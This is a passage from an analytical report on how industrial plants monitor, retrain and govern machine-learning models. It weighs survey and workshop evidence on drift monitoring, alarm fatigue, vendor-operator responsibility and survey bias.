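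Both figures could be right, because someone who monitors only one of ten models still counts as a person who monitors. For a plant with dozens of models, the share of models monitored is more useful.

*ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (Zimelewicz, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 188 practitioners from early 2022 that also found little monitoring. About a third said that fewer than 20% of the projects in production had monitored models. The breakdown is almost identical to the one behind the 39% estimate, so the two papers probably analyse the same survey and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

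About 71% of the respondents to that question said their organisations didn't follow MLOps, a set of practices for automating the deployment and upkeep of models. The question gave an automated pipeline for retraining and deployment as an example, which suggests that many teams retrained by hand. Retraining by hand can be an advantage in a plant, because somebody has a chance to test each version before it goes live. But the survey doesn't report whether anyone did, or who approved the result.

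In Naveed and colleagues' survey, retraining was a common remedy for lost accuracy and drift, and some teams triggered it automatically. About 60% of participants said they usually found and fixed problems within two days. An engineer who must wait a month to score a 30-day forecast couldn't work that quickly. The answers also leave out problems nobody noticed, so the typical delay may be longer than reported.

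In the same survey, about 75% of the people who monitored their systems had run into problems in use, compared with roughly half of those who didn't monitor. Monitoring may reveal problems, or people may start monitoring after they run into problems. Either way, a lack of reported problems is weaker evidence that a model is healthy when nobody is monitoring it.

Only 8% of the difficulties participants described concerned data quality or availability, including missing ground truth. This seems to conflict with the NIST workshops, but the two groups may have had different systems in mind. An online shop learns within minutes whether a customer bought the recommended product, while confirmed outcomes for the generator model arrive late or never.

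Interviews can explain decisions that a questionnaire misses, but few interview studies seem to have covered process plants. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, draws on eight interview studies in fields including finance, healthcare, retail and cars. None is listed under power, water or chemicals, though a category labelled "multiple" may include them. Naveed and colleagues also describe a study based on ten interviews about safety-critical systems. Its participants were unsure which checks to run while a system was operating and said that safety standards lacked technical guidance on monitoring. This fits what the standards contain, but ten interviews can't show how widespread the problem is.

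### Alarm fatigue

Some participants in Naveed and colleagues' study said that false alarms caused alert fatigue and that thresholds were hard to set. Only 34% of the participants, about 31 people, answered the question about difficulties. The participants worked on machine-learning systems and were not control-room operators, and the results don't include how many alarms they received. The evidence that operators would ignore a model monitor is therefore indirect and comes mostly from accidents with ordinary process alarms, such as the explosions at the Australian gas plant.

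A plant can measure without a survey whether operators still trust a monitor's alarms. Its control system usually records when each alarm starts and when an operator acknowledges it. Engineers can check how often operators act after acknowledging an alarm, for example by checking a sensor or switching to fallback. If that share falls from 60% to 10% over a year while the monitor's accuracy stays the same, operators have probably stopped trusting it.

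### Who is responsible, the vendor or the operator?

The NIST workshops left open who should monitor an AI system and who should fix the problems that monitoring finds. Attendees complained that they couldn't see what outside applications did with their data, and that vendors released new features faster than customers could arrange to monitor them.

The table illustrates how knowledge might be divided for a generator model that runs in a vendor's cloud. It is not a survey result.

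| Party | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| AI vendor | Model version, training data, known weaknesses | That the crew fitted a new type of bearing |
| Cloud host | Connections, accounts, outages | Whether a forecast was right |
| Automation vendor | What the controllers accept, and from which accounts | How the model reaches its decisions |
| Plant operator | Repairs, process changes, confirmed failures | That the vendor retrained the model last night |

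Suppose a vendor updates the model on Monday night without telling the operator, and the risk scores jump on Tuesday morning. The operator suspects a sensor and sends a technician, while the vendor assumes the plant has changed. If the vendor had told the operator about the update, they could have compared the two versions within an hour.

European law will assign some of these duties for high-risk systems, and CISA suggests contract terms for others. The surveys suggest that many operators are in a weak position to negotiate, though they don't show what operators' contracts require. In the larger SANS survey, 58% of respondents said they would have to stop operating within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared, and 10% said they could continue indefinitely. Only 20% had a fully functional programme for managing supplier risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Plants depend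 far more on their control systems than on a forecasting model, but when the same vendor sells both, an operator may find it hard to insist on seeing the model's test results.

### How far to trust the answers

All these figures are self-reported, and none of the surveys describes a plant inspection to check the answers. Some of the 26% who said their AI could write to control systems may have been wrong, as may some of those who said it couldn't.

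Survey results can also be skewed if plants that use AI are more likely to answer. Suppose 200 of 1,000 plants use AI for process control. If half of those plants answer a survey about AI, but only a fifth of the other 800 do, there will be 100 answers from plants with AI and 160 from plants without it. The survey would then put the share of plants using AI at 38%, although the true share is 20%. It is unknown whether SANS's figure of 37% is too high for this reason.

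The Takepoint survey was sponsored by two security companies, BlastWave and Nozomi Networks, which sells monitoring for industrial networks. Sponsors can influence a survey through the choice of questions and headlines, without changing any answers. The "less than 8%" in this survey's headline refers to the 7.9% of respondents who had deployed AI for several cybersecurity functions. That figure would exclude a chemical plant that had an AI controller on every column but used conventional security software.

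A larger sample doesn't remove this kind of bias. Digital Watch's *Cisco report highlights cybersecurity risks and benefits of industrial AI* describes a survey of 1,000 professionals in 19 countries, in which 48% named security as their biggest networking challenge. Cisco has a commercial interest in that finding because it sells both network equipment and security products.

The academic surveys are less commercially motivated, but their samples are also unrepresentative. Naveed and colleagues recruited 63 people mainly through direct messages on LinkedIn and another 28 through Prolific, a website that pays participants. More than a third of the 91 lived in Pakistan. Zimelewicz and colleagues relied on partner companies and social media, and many of their answers came from Brazil.

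Direct observation would be more reliable than surveys and workshops. An auditor could pick 50 industrial models at random from companies willing to take part, then read their version histories, test reports and account permissions. For each version, the auditor would record why the model was retrained, who approved the release and whether a red team had attacked it. If none of the 50 models had ever faced a red team, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 6% on the share of models at willing companies that had.
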